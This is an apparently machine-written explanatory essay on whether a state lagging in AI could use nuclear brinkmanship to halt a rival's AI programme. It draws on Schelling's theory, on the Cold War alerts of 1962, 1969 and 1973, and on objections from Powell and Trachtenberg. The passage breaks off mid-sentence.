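# Nuclear brinkmanship as a way to stop a rival's AI programme

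## The problem of threatening nuclear war over a rival's AI

Nuclear brinkmanship means coercing a rival by raising the risk of a nuclear war that neither side wants. Strategists developed the idea during the Cold War, with Berlin and Cuba in mind. Now that the United States and China are competing in artificial intelligence (AI), brinkmanship has another possible use. A nuclear-armed state that has fallen behind in AI (the lagging state) might try to frighten the state in front (the leading state) into stopping its AI programme.

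Suppose the lagging state believes that its rival's AI will leave it defenceless within a year or two. It cannot catch up in that time, and it doubts that sabotage would do more than slow the rival down. It could threaten a nuclear attack unless the AI programme stops by a deadline. But the rival would fire back, so the lagging state would be destroying itself to avoid domination. Both governments know this, so the rival can reasonably carry on and wait for the deadline to pass.

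### Second strikes, deterrence and compellence

The rival can fire back because it has a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate devastatingly after a nuclear attack. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, described in an interview with 80,000 Hours how governments protect this ability. The United States spreads its weapons over hardened silos, bombers and submarines. Britain relies on submarines alone, while Russia and China also move missiles around on large trucks. An attacker would have to find almost all of these weapons at the same time. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one submarine could be catastrophic for the attacker even if the rest of the strike succeeded.

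When two states both have a secure second strike, each can destroy the other no matter who shoots first. This condition, called mutual assured destruction, held between the United States and the Soviet Union for much of the Cold War and still holds between the United States and Russia. Even a much smaller arsenal protects a state a good deal. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon gives the example of North Korea, whose population is 7 per cent that of the United States and whose economy is minuscule, but whose nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Before 1945, such a country would have needed a powerful ally to be that secure.

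North Korea's arsenal works by deterrence, which uses a threat to keep a rival from starting something. Compellence uses a threat to make a rival do something, or stop something already under way. The United States tried both in the Kuwait crisis of 1990 and 1991. After Iraq occupied Kuwait, American forces gathered in Saudi Arabia to keep the Iraqi army from going further. It went no further, but it may never have intended to, and this kind of uncertainty often makes deterrence's successes hard to count. The United States and the United Nations also told Iraq to leave Kuwait by 15 January 1991, but Iraq stayed until a war drove it out. A demand that a rival halt its AI programme resembles the Kuwait deadline, because the work is already under way and the rival's leaders would have to give up something they have. Scholars generally find that compellence succeeds less often than deterrence.

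Both depend on credibility, the rival's belief that the state making the threat would carry it out. It is easy to believe that a state would retaliate for a nuclear attack on its capital, but much harder to believe that it would start a nuclear war because a foreign company has begun training a larger model, at least while its own cities are standing and could stay that way.

### What the lagging state is afraid of

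The fear concerns two stages of AI, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI matches people across most intellectual work. One system could draft a contract, debug a flight-control program and plan a chemistry experiment, each as well as a good professional. Superintelligence is far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. It might find in an afternoon a flaw in a missile-warning network that the network's builders had missed for thirty years.

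AGI could lead to superintelligence quickly. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) explain that AI doing AI research helps to build better AI, which then does the research better still. This feedback loop is called an intelligence explosion. They think coding agents' current role in AI engineering is arguably its early stage, though they also cite sceptics who expect procurement and production to hold the effects back.

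For a nuclear-armed state, the military question is whether a rival's AI could take away its ability to launch a second strike. Lalwani and Winter-Levy list three ways an attacker could do this: locate and destroy the whole arsenal in one blow, disable the networks through which leaders send launch orders, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever survived. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that autonomous weapons could attack command posts very fast and that AI-based intelligence work could make submarines and missiles much easier to find. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, use the term "strategic monopoly" for the extreme case, in which one state's AI upends the nuclear balance and that state can decide whether its rivals survive. They distinguish this from a milder outcome in which the leading state can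 coerce others but nuclear deterrence still holds.

Fearon doubts that the extreme case will come. A state gets only one attempt at a disarming strike and can't rehearse it against the real target, and an enormous number of things would have to go right together. Even a perfect missile shield would not rule out retaliation, because a desperate state could smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities the way traffickers smuggle drugs. If Fearon is right, a lagging state with a well-hidden arsenal can tolerate a great deal of AI progress by its rival. But its leaders might not agree with him. Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that fear that a rival is close to a disarming strike could drive a state to act, even if the strike is not technically feasible.

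A state that threatens nuclear war because it expects a rival's AI to make its arsenal vulnerable faces a timing problem. It can use that threat only while its arsenal would survive an attack. Early on, it has little evidence that the rival's AI is dangerous, but if it waits for better evidence, the threat may already be losing its force.

### Threatening risk instead of war

The proposed solution is to threaten a growing risk of war rather than a deliberate decision to start one. A government that would never choose certain destruction may still accept a small chance of it for something vital. So the lagging state takes steps that make an unintended war somewhat more likely, and offers to undo them once the rival stops. It might put missile crews on alert, send more submarines to sea or hold exercises close to the rival's forces. These steps don't commit its leaders to launching anything,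 but they are frightening because crews misread radar screens, officers under pressure exceed their orders and small clashes grow. The economist Thomas Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance.

Suppose, for illustration, that a standoff carries a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war each week. Either side could tolerate one such week. Over half a year, both face a chance of about 23 per cent, and one side may decide before then that the dispute is not worth the risk.

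Winter-Levy describes such contests as depending more on a balance of nerves than on a balance of power. The side that cares more about the outcome, and will run the higher risk, tends to get its way. A state with fewer chips and weaker models could therefore still win, which is why the idea appeals to anyone considering a lagging state's options. But the leading state may care just as much. If its leaders believe that AI will decide who dominates the century, stopping their programme will look terrible to them too.

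Rendall and colleagues come close to applying the idea to AI. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to keep a nuclear-armed rival from an activity that looks harmless. Still, they think either might *risk* nuclear war, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, rather than accept a rival's decisive advantage. They consider this especially likely if the rival's AI were evidently going through an intelligence explosion. But an intelligence explosion would be harder to detect than the missiles, which Washington had photographed, because it would take place inside the rival's computers.

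### A strike, a threat and a shared risk

It is easy to confuse this kind of pressure with two other things that a lagging state might do about a rival's AI.

A deliberate strike on AI facilities works by damaging data centres, chip plants or power supplies, and it does not require the rival's consent. The attacker could use malicious code, conventional missiles or conceivably nuclear weapons. There are loose precedents from the nuclear age. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, examines whether AGI could tempt states into war, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to a rival. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) cites a war game about a race to superintelligence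 in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is weak evidence about real governments, since players don't suffer the consequences of a war, but it does show that people playing a lagging state readily think of using force. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the 2025 proposal that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them, also depends on the ability to do damage.

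A government that threatens deliberate nuclear use names a demand and says it will launch if the rival refuses. The threat does no immediate damage, but if the rival refuses, the government's leaders must choose to carry it out and start a war that would destroy their own country. Stating the threat more forcefully or solemnly does not help much, because the leaders would still face the same choice.

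Raising shared risk takes that final choice away. If the rival refuses to stop, the alerts and patrols continue, and a nuclear war could start without anyone deciding on it. The lagging state and its rival both face this danger from the first day until one side gives way. The danger also has to be real. If leaders had perfect control over every crew and commander, the rival would have only a deliberate launch to fear, and it would again doubt the threat.

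Actual crises combine the danger of a deliberate attack with the shared risk of unintended escalation. A missile attack on a data centre is a deliberate strike, but it also raises the shared risk because it could set off an escalation that neither government wanted. Submarines leaving port in large numbers may look to the other government like preparation for a deliberate launch. When a rival backs down in such a crisis, it can be very hard to tell which danger persuaded it.

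### The lagging state in December 2026

The leading state is the United States, and the obvious candidate for the lagging state is China. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI ability into a single index. On that index, every frontier model from 2023 to early 2026 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. In late November 2026, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months, as American restrictions on chips and on copying from American models tighten.

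The Chinese state newspaper China Daily gives a different account. Its article *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that the best Chinese models were within about 3 per cent of their American rivals in October, the narrowest gap on record. Both accounts can be true, because a few per cent on a test may represent many months of work, particularly once the leading models' scores bunch near the top of the scale.

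The gap also depends on the task. In July 2026 British and American government institutes tested how well Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could carry out cyberattacks. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the tests, which included turning a given software flaw into a complete working attack. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models. A government worried about the networks that carry its launch orders would probably find this comparison more alarming than a general index.

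China's shortage of computing power looks harder to fix than its lag in models. In November 2026 Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite pictures of cooling equipment to estimate the size of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They estimated its working capacity as equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a likely range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much. Even the top of the range would be only about an eighth of Colossus 2. A broad search of Chinese data centres found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, and Cottier and Bye expect the site to stay far behind Colossus until at least 2028. The bottleneck is the supply of chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate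 that Huawei's output will provide roughly a twenty-fifth of the total computing power of Nvidia's, and they think Huawei is unlikely to catch up.

If AI progress stays steady, a nuclear power can live with a lag of seven or nine months. The lag becomes much more serious if AI takes over AI research, because that research depends on computing power and the side with more of it could pull away. Beijing probably does not see things this way. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and a government that does not expect superintelligence soon has little reason to risk nuclear war over it. Russia is further behind in AI and has an economy about a fifteenth the size of America's, but Winter-Levy observes that it can always raise the risk of nuclear escalation or accident over matters it cares about enough.

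### Two separate questions

It is unclear whether raising the shared risk of war makes a nuclear-armed rival back down. Schelling thought it could, and the Cuban missile crisis is the usual example. But leaders who back down may be responding to other things, such as their weaker conventional forces nearby or the fear of a deliberate attack. If the danger of accidental war had little effect on leaders in the Cold War, that history gives little reason to expect it to stop a rival's AI programme.

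Even if nuclear threats can force a rival to back down in other disputes, they might not work when the demand is about AI. Khrushchev could ship his missiles home from Cuba and let the United States confirm their removal from the air. An AI programme advances gradually, in data centres that also serve hospitals and banks, and a government that promised to stop could continue the work in another data centre. The lagging state would have to define what counts as stopping, find out whether it had happened, and persuade the leading state that the threat of nuclear war would end when the work did.

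## Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance, 1959 to 1966

Thomas Schelling taught economics at Harvard and had been on the senior staff of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that did much of its early work for the US Air Force. He treated nuclear threats as a kind of bargaining and noticed that some of them are convincing without any effort. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling (1966) observes that nobody seems to doubt that American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that American missiles would strike Russia if Russia attacked France.

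If Moscow believed that Washington would launch a general war over every minor offence, Washington could demand whatever it liked. The Russians would take little comfort in knowing that Americans would die too. But Soviet leaders would expect Washington to reconsider at the last moment and give them what Schelling's children called "one more chance".

An old way to make a threat believable is to give up the option of backing down. Soldiers who burn the bridge behind them have to stand and fight, and the enemy can see this. The 7,000 American soldiers in West Berlin served a similar purpose. They could not have stopped the Soviet army, but their deaths would have been so public that the United States would have had to respond. This approach works best for defending a clear line that the other side would have to cross. A government that wants something changed has no such line and will struggle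 to prove that it would have to destroy itself if it did not get its way, so it may do better to threaten something smaller.

### Threatening a fraction of a disaster

In *Randomization of threats and promises*, a RAND paper dated 5 June 1959, Schelling focused on random moves in conflicts where the players also share some interests and often want the other side to anticipate them correctly. Game theorists valued random moves mainly for concealment, because an opponent cannot predict a player who lets a coin decide. In the conflicts Schelling studied, a lottery can also divide things that cannot be split. If two people want the same painting, they can toss a coin for it, and before the coin lands each has a half chance of owning it.

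Leaving the outcome to chance can also make a threat smaller. In Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued 1980), a person who has only a grenade, and wishes it were tear gas, can threaten a suitable percentage chance that the grenade will go off. A smaller threat is useful because threats sometimes fail. The message may not get through, or the threatener may have misjudged what the rival wants. If a threat were certain to work, an oversized one would do no harm, because nobody would have to carry it out. An oversized promise is a burden even when it works, because the promiser then has to keep it.

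Schelling works this out in a small game. Two sides dispute a prize worth 1 to whichever of them has it and 0 to the other. If the rival refuses to hand it over, a disaster follows with probability π, leaving the rival with −X and the threatener with −Y. The rival's expected payoff from refusing is (1 − π) − πX, and conceding gives it 0, so the threat works only if π is greater than 1/(1 + X). This threshold is the rival's critical risk, the highest probability of disaster it will accept rather than concede. If P is the chance that the threat fails for some unrelated reason, the threatener's expected payoff is 1 − P − PπY, so making the threat is better than not making it only if π is less than (1 − P)/(PY).

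Suppose that the disaster is 99 times as bad for each side as the prize is good, and that one threat in ten fails. The rival will give way once the chance of disaster passes 1 per cent, and the threat is worth making as long as the chance stays below about 9 per cent. At 2 per cent, the threatener's expected gain is about 0.7 of the prize. A threat of certain disaster would win the prize just as often, but its failure would ruin both sides, so the threatener's expected loss would be nine times the size of the prize.

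This calculation assumes that small threats fail no more often than large ones. Schelling admits that this is a special assumption. It holds if some burglars steal for money and are always deterred by a sufficient penalty, while the rest steal for fun and are deterred by no available penalty. If burglars instead vary by degrees in how easily they are deterred, a higher chance of punishment deters more of them. Anyone threatening an unfamiliar government would then have to weigh a larger threat's better chance of success against the worse result if it failed.

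### Leaving the decision to chance

The game also assumes that the threatener will abide by the lottery. A real government could lose the draw and then decline to start the war. A rival that expected this would ignore a threat of a 2 per cent chance of war, just as it would ignore a threat of certain war.

Schelling says a threatener should usually say that he *will* act, because saying that he *may* act admits that he has kept the choice. The exception is a threat whose outcome he does not fully control. Since even he cannot be sure what will happen, the rival gains nothing by guessing what he would prefer. The uncertainty has to come from something other than his own choice, such as an accident, a third party or a fault in the decision-making process.

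Schelling's purest example is an imaginary black box with a roulette wheel inside. The wheel spins once a day, each time with a small, known chance of provoking total war. The threatener shows the Russians that the box will keep running until they comply and that he cannot switch it off. He never has to choose war, so the Russians cannot count on his reluctance to choose it.

The threatener must still choose to create the risk, but that choice is much easier to believe than a decision to start a war. The risk must be small enough that he is willing to create it and large enough that his rival does better to comply than refuse. When both sides dread the same disaster, whether such a level of risk exists depends on how much each wants the prize.

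### The climbers and the boat

Schelling defined brinkmanship as "the deliberate creation of a recognizable risk of war", a risk that its creator does not completely control. He pictured the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper towards a chasm, rather than a cliff edge where a person can stand firmly and decide whether to jump. Two people are roped together on the slope, and one starts walking down. He does not want to fall and his companion knows that, but the ground is irregular and neither can tell quite how much each step adds to the danger. If he slips, he will drag the other down with him. The companion can therefore be frightened into giving way even if he never believes that the first man would jump.

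The journalist Michael Kinsley, a former student of Schelling's, recalled a classroom version of the threat, which the historian Jeffrey Kimball quotes in History News Network's *Did Thomas C. Schelling Invent the Madman Theory?*. Two people stand at a cliff, chained together at the ankle, and one will win a large prize when the other gives in. The way to win is to dance closer and closer to the edge, so that the other person fears a slip. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) lists pretending to be mad as a separate technique, in which the rival fears a deliberate jump.

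Schelling's rowing boat example is about making someone act. If one passenger says, "Row, or I'll drown us both," the other won't believe him. But if he starts rocking the boat, it may tip over whether he wants it to or not, which gives the other a reason to row. This works only if the danger is real, so the person rocking the boat is also at risk from the moment he begins.

A third story in *The Strategy of Conflict* explains why the risk must come in degrees. A hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who presses the accelerator to the floor and promises to slow down once the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. However quickly the hitchhiker obeys, both are in danger for a while, so the driver needs a speed that is frightening but probably survivable. If the car were instead safe below sixty and certain to skid off the road at sixty, the driver would have no reason to reach sixty, and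 the hitchhiker, knowing this, would keep his gun.

### How alerts and small wars create risk

Governments have no randomising device, so Schelling had to find the element of chance in ordinary crises. Part of it comes from how governments make decisions. A choice made in a hurry may depend on who is in the room or whether somebody has finished a study. An officer acting on delegated authority may not decide as the president would have. Even cool-headed leaders who enter a crisis expecting to get out of it can therefore fail despite their best efforts.

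Alerts add to the danger. When tension rises, each side readies its forces and has more reason to react quickly, because the other might strike first. A false alarm is then more dangerous. Schelling suggests Soviet leaders could notice that the risk of war rose when they put pressure on other countries and fell when they relaxed it. This effect could be an unintended by-product of precautions the United States would have taken anyway.

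He adds that a crisis that ends peacefully does not prove that the risk was small, any more than surviving one round of Russian roulette proves that the game is safe. This is true, but it makes the theory hard to test. A long run of crises without a nuclear war would be some evidence that the risk is low, but a few such crises are compatible with either a serious or a negligible danger.

Moving troops can have the same effect as an alert. In 1958 the United States landed soldiers in Lebanon during a crisis there. Their usefulness in battle depended on whom they fought and where, but their presence made any Soviet move into Lebanon, Jordan or perhaps Iraq much more likely to bring American forces into a direct fight with Soviet or Soviet-backed ones. Once there, the Americans would also find it harder to leave gracefully. Schelling believed that the landing succeeded precisely because it was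 risky, but he offered no evidence of what Soviet leaders were thinking.

The same reasoning changes the purpose of a limited war, one that both sides try to keep short of an all-out nuclear exchange. People usually judged the Western armies in Europe by whether they could hold back a Soviet attack. Schelling considered two ways they could make an attack less attractive. They could inflict direct losses of soldiers, money and territory, and they could raise the risk of general war, which the attacker and the defender share. Once great powers are fighting, a misunderstanding can set off a chain of responses that neither side can stop, and even careful governments cannot remove that danger. If the defender is going to lose the local battle, this risk may be its main threat.

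Schelling disliked the common description of the troops in Europe as a trip wire, which either sets off all-out war or fails completely. He preferred to imagine several wires in a row. Crossing each wire might or might not start the war, and the daily chance of war rises as the enemy advances. Even if the attacker keeps coming, the defender has not committed itself to suicide. If the chance of all-out war is 1 in 20, for example, there is a 19 in 20 chance that both sides escape it.

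On this view, a defender in a limited war may want to keep the risk of all-out war moderate rather than as low as possible. Introducing a new weapon or widening the battlefield then has a military effect and also adds to the doubt about whether anyone can keep the war limited. A government cannot create that doubt with words, for example by announcing that it was only 2 per cent ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7 per cent ready today.

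In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling also called for forces that could survive an attack and respond with "care, control, and sensitivity", and so reduce the danger of war by accident or false alarm. This was in tension with his threat that leaves something to chance, because better control makes a crisis less likely to get out of control and so gives a rival less to fear. Later theorists disagreed about how much danger remains when leaders on both sides can still stop.

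### What compellence needs

*The Art of Commitment* uses the example of two drivers to distinguish deterrence from compellence, a word Schelling offered for want of a better one. A driver who parks across a road deters the next driver, who must decide whether to crash. To compel the parked driver to move, the second driver must go so fast that he can no longer stop and only the parked driver can prevent a collision.

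A side that wants to compel an opponent has to act first, whereas one that wants to deter an attack can lay a minefield and wait indefinitely. A threat to throw a large bomb unless someone moves is not believable until the bomb is in the air, when moving no longer helps. The compelling side therefore has to start with a less final action.

The threatening state has to keep up the pressure until the rival acts, so it must choose a form of pressure that it can bear itself. In *The Strategy of Conflict* Schelling suggests a 1 per cent risk of enormous disaster for each week of refusal, which he compares loosely to suffering 1 per cent of the disaster every week. A much higher risk would defeat the purpose of the threat, because the danger continues while the rival is complying. If compliance takes a week, a 10 per cent daily risk of war would mean a 52 per cent chance of war before the rival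 had finished, compared with about 0.7 per cent for a daily risk of 0.1 per cent.

The demand also needs a deadline, or the rival can keep putting off compliance. A deterrent threat needs no date, because it is carried out only if the rival does what was forbidden. The deadline must leave time to obey, and the pressure has to last as long as the demand does. Schelling's example of a badly timed threat is one to bomb Cuba next Thursday unless the Russians are out by next month, since the bombing would come before the deadline.

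The rival has to know what will end the pressure and believe that it will end. "One more step and I shoot" is a threat only if the person who stops can expect to live. A sentry gives that assurance by never having fired at anyone who kept back. The demand "Go back" doesn't specify how far, so a rival who retreats a mile may be told to retreat another. Promises matter even more when compliance takes a long time or means never resuming something, as it would with an AI programme. In such cases, Schelling says, the threatener needs a pledge, a guarantee or a hostage, or must be able to start the pressure again.

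Obeying can also be humiliating. A government that backs away from an attack can claim that it never meant to attack, but Moscow could hardly claim that it had been about to remove its missiles from Cuba anyway. A private or vague demand may be easier to accept without losing face, though vagueness makes it harder to know what to do.

The American blockade of Cuba in October 1962 met many of these requirements. Kennedy had to act first because his warnings had failed and the Soviet missiles were already there. The blockade did little immediate damage, and the Soviet government had about 48 hours to decide whether its ships should turn back. The American demand was clear, and the Soviets could meet it fairly quickly. The blockade could not remove the missiles by itself, but it threatened an encounter at sea that might lead to something much worse.

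Schelling's ideal was pressure that the threatener could not stop once it had begun, and that would end automatically when the rival complied. He found it hard to name important international events that fitted, although an armed convoy on the motorway to Berlin might sometimes come close. Usually the threatener can back out, though with some loss, and the rival may hold firm in the hope that it will. Starting the pressure then only begins a war of nerves, which the threatener may lose. Schelling still thought this an improvement for the side that wants a change, because if neither side acts, the rival gets what it wants.

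### Why a weaker state has a chance

Schelling illustrates how a small power might use such pressure on a large one by imagining a European country with a modest nuclear force that tells the Soviet Union to get out of Hungary. The Russians would ignore a threat of terrible damage, because the country could not bring itself to do anything so suicidal. In Schelling's example, it instead sends one missile a day over the Soviet Union, each carrying a nuclear weapon that a random device will explode somewhere over Russia unless the Russians shoot it down first. The Russians protest, but the missiles keep coming. The country has no hope of winning a war, but it is exposing itself and the Soviet Union to a growing chance of one, which the Russians can reduce by leaving Hungary.

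Schelling meant this as an analogy for milder actions, such as sending an armoured column to Berlin. The size of the two arsenals matters less here than it would in a battle, because both countries would suffer in the same war. The outcome depends on how each country weighs that war against what is in dispute. In the game described earlier, a rival that cares little about the prize has a large X, because disaster would be so much worse for it than losing the prize, so it gives way at a low risk. Extra divisions or warheads would hardly change this if the war would destroy the rival anyway.

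Western governments made the same calculation when the Soviet Union intervened in Hungary in 1956. As Schelling reads it, they held back because the Soviet Union was strong enough, and likely enough to fight, that Hungary did not seem worth the risk. Their reason was not that they thought the Soviet Union was stronger or would suffer less in a war.

The weaker state still needs enough weapons to make a war disastrous for its rival, and it must be more willing than its rival to bear the risk, which being weaker does not guarantee. Its rival can also raise the risk of war. Conventional strength matters too, because a state that can win the local fight leaves its opponent to decide whether to escalate. Schelling accepted this in the case of Cuba. A footnote to *The Art of Commitment* calls American superiority in the Caribbean, coupled with superiority in strategic weapons, "crucial" to the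 removal of the missiles, though it gives equal weight to the way both governments treated the dispute as a Caribbean one. The United States may well have been more willing to run risks over Cuba, but it was also the stronger side, so the crisis is poor evidence that a weaker state could have done the same.

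## Cold War alerts and the dispute over where the risk comes from

The United States put its nuclear forces on alert in October 1962, October 1969 and October 1973, each time partly to send Moscow a message. Declassified records and the recollections of Soviet officials provide some evidence of how Moscow understood it. They also bear on a weak point in Schelling's theory. His "threat that leaves something to chance" requires a danger that leaders do not fully control, but in all three cases the president and the Soviet leader could still have refused to launch.

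### Cuba, October 1962

President Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba, which he called a "quarantine", on 22 October 1962. That evening American forces went to DEFCON 3, the middle of a five-step scale on which 1 means nuclear war. Two days later the command that ran the bombers and long-range missiles went to DEFCON 2 for the first time. General David Burchinal, then on the Air Force staff, later recalled that the Americans knew the Soviets could see all these moves. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, described the blockade as a political message to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, rather than a way of shooting Russians.

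Khrushchev had expected Washington to accept the missiles once they were in place. On 26 October he wrote to Kennedy about a tightening "knot of war" and offered to remove the missiles if the United States lifted the blockade and promised not to invade Cuba. In a second letter the next day, he also demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

On that day, Saturday 27 October, the pilot of an American U-2 spy plane lost his way near the North Pole and strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American F-102 fighters went up to bring him home. Because of the alert, the F-102s were carrying air-to-air missiles with nuclear warheads, and in practice their pilots could decide whether to fire them. The U-2 got back safely. The same day, Soviet officers shot down another U-2 over Cuba without Moscow's permission, killing its pilot.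 Kennedy's advisers had agreed earlier in the week to answer such an attack by bombing an anti-aircraft site, but Kennedy decided to wait.

Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to withdraw the missiles. In his message that day, he complained about the stray U-2, which Soviet forces could have mistaken for a nuclear bomber. He also knew by then that his officers had fired without orders and that Fidel Castro was urging a nuclear strike on the United States. Kennedy had privately promised to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

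In *Deterrence and the Cold War*, Lebow and Stein (1995) used newly declassified documents and interviews with Soviet and American officials to reconstruct what the leaders were thinking. They conclude that Kennedy and Khrushchev both moved towards compromise because they feared war, and that Kennedy worried escalation could set off a chain of events ending in nuclear war. This is good evidence that shared risk mattered. But Khrushchev also had reason to fear a deliberate American invasion of Cuba, which Kennedy promised not to carry out, so nobody can say how far the accidents alone would have moved him.

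### The secret alert of October 1969

In October 1969 President Nixon tried to frighten the Soviet Union and North Vietnam, hoping the Soviets would push North Vietnam into a peace settlement. For more than two weeks American forces carried out what the Pentagon called a readiness test. The plan was for Soviet intelligence to notice the unusual activity and worry. The government kept the test from the public and did not tell most commanders what it was for.

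In the last stage, eighteen B-52 bombers with thermonuclear weapons flew towards Soviet airspace, turned away and circled nearby, according to *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, an article by the political scientists Pauly and McDermott in *International Security* (winter 2022/23). Nixon had explained the thinking to his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, as the "Madman theory". He wanted the North Vietnamese to believe that he was obsessed with communism, that nobody could restrain him when he was angry, and that he had his hand on the nuclear button. He told Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, to shake his head at the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and say that the president was out of control.

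Some of the danger was real. One base used untrained crews to load the bombers, and two B-52s flew so close together that a classified report later called the operation unsafe. The Soviet Union and China were also close to war that month, so Soviet officers had another reason to be nervous about bombers near their border.

Historians have not found anything that the alert achieved. Soviet intelligence probably noticed it, but there is no good evidence that Soviet leaders connected it with Vietnam. Dobrynin concluded from Nixon's attempts to seem unpredictable that he was not a strong leader. Nguyen Co Thach, a former North Vietnamese negotiator, told the historian Jeffrey Kimball in 1994 that Nixon had wanted to threaten them with a big stick, but that the stick got smaller with every American withdrawal. Thach was speaking 25 years later about Nixon's threats in general, but his remark suggests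 that Hanoi judged how much Nixon cared about Vietnam by the number of American troops there, so bombers in the far north could do little to change its judgement.

### The Middle East, October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. By 24 October Israeli troops had surrounded an Egyptian army, despite a ceasefire the superpowers had arranged. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, proposed to Nixon that their two countries send troops to enforce the ceasefire. He added that the Soviet Union might have to consider acting alone if the United States would not take part. Kissinger and a few other senior officials met at the White House that night without Nixon. Shortly before midnight they put American forces around the world on DEFCON 3.

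The two governments were talking throughout. Kissinger warned that Washington would not accept Soviet troops in any form. Pauly and McDermott quote Dobrynin's reply that people in Moscow "have become so angry, they want troops".

Soviet leaders learned of the alert within hours, and the Politburo, their ruling committee, met to discuss it on 25 October. Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who took notes at its meetings during the war, later described the members as surprised and angry. They did not see what Brezhnev's letter had to do with a nuclear alert. Some wanted to mobilise in reply. Alexei Kosygin, the prime minister, objected that it made no sense to fight the United States over Egypt and Syria, and Brezhnev decided not to respond.

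No Soviet troops went to Egypt, but by Israelyan's account most of the Politburo had opposed sending them anyway. American officials could easily think that the alert had stopped them. The United Nations sent a peacekeeping force without superpower soldiers, and Washington pressed Israel to let supplies through to the surrounded army, which gave Brezhnev much of what he wanted. Lebow and Stein note that the political scientist Richard Betts was reluctant to credit any nuclear threat with success without knowing what the other government had said in private. Some record of the private Soviet discussions in 1973 exists, and it contains little evidence that the alert worked.

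### Can leaders in control leave anything to chance?

In 1985 Robert Powell, a political scientist who later built formal models of brinkmanship, raised a basic objection to Schelling's threat. If both sides have a secure second strike, neither gains anything by starting an all-out nuclear war, so a rational leader will stop short of one, whatever has happened so far. Even a limited nuclear attack should stay limited, because each further step is a decision and the last is suicidal. The threat depends on somebody taking that last step, which Powell thought so implausible that "there is nothing to be left to chance", unless the war began through an accident or an irrational act.

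To illustrate the objection with invented numbers, suppose a crisis has a 30 per cent chance of producing a deadly incident, such as a collision between fighter aircraft, and a leader facing such an incident has a 2 per cent chance of responding in a way that ends in nuclear war. The shared risk of nuclear war is then 0.6 per cent. Powell's rational leader always stops short of nuclear war, so the 2 per cent becomes zero and the shared risk does too, however many incidents occur.

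The events of 27 October 1962 partly support his argument, since Kennedy did not order any bombing after losing a plane and its pilot. False warnings are a harder case for it, because a sensible leader can make a terrible decision on bad information. During the Cuban crisis the United States hurriedly turned some early-warning radars to face south, and these were prone to false reports of missiles. Even after a false warning, a leader whose weapons can survive an attack has less reason to launch before the first bomb lands.

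The historian Marc Trachtenberg challenged the same idea on different grounds. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023), a published debate on the article of the same name, revisits his study of how the First World War began. Strategists had long believed that statesmen lost control of events to military timetables in July 1914. Trachtenberg found very little evidence for this. In his account, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, gave up on peace after weeks of exhausting negotiation and chose to let events take their course, which Trachtenberg called an "abdication of control" rather than a loss of it.

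He was also disputing the broader theory that great powers can stumble into war without deciding to. He argued that this theory rests to an extraordinary degree on the 1914 crisis, and that much American thinking about nuclear risk rests on the theory. He also disliked its effect on politicians, who can use it to blame impersonal forces for what they have done.

Other scholars dispute Trachtenberg's reading of July 1914. A reply on H-Diplo, an online forum for diplomatic historians, argues instead that the approach to the brink produced much of the pressure to negotiate, so it is a mistake to treat the two as separate. Germany's late interest in a settlement may show how hard each side was bargaining and need not mean that Germany had decided on war. On this view, the danger of war can push governments to compromise whether they fear a planned attack or an accident.

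Even so, if Trachtenberg is right, the theory has lost its best example of a great war that began because leaders lost control. The Cuban missile crisis cannot replace it, since none of the frightening incidents during the crisis led to war.

### Three ways to create risk without giving up the choice

In Schelling's account, the risk comes from outside the threatener's control. A post on the nuclear weapons blog Arms Control Wonk (2017) says that much later writing only elaborates his list of sources of risk, and that a possible loss of control is useful for his purposes. Pauly and McDermott want to change the account itself. They accept Powell's point that somebody still has to choose nuclear war, but argue that some risk remains because the person choosing is human. In terms of the example above, they think the 2 per cent is real. They identify three mechanisms that can create risk.

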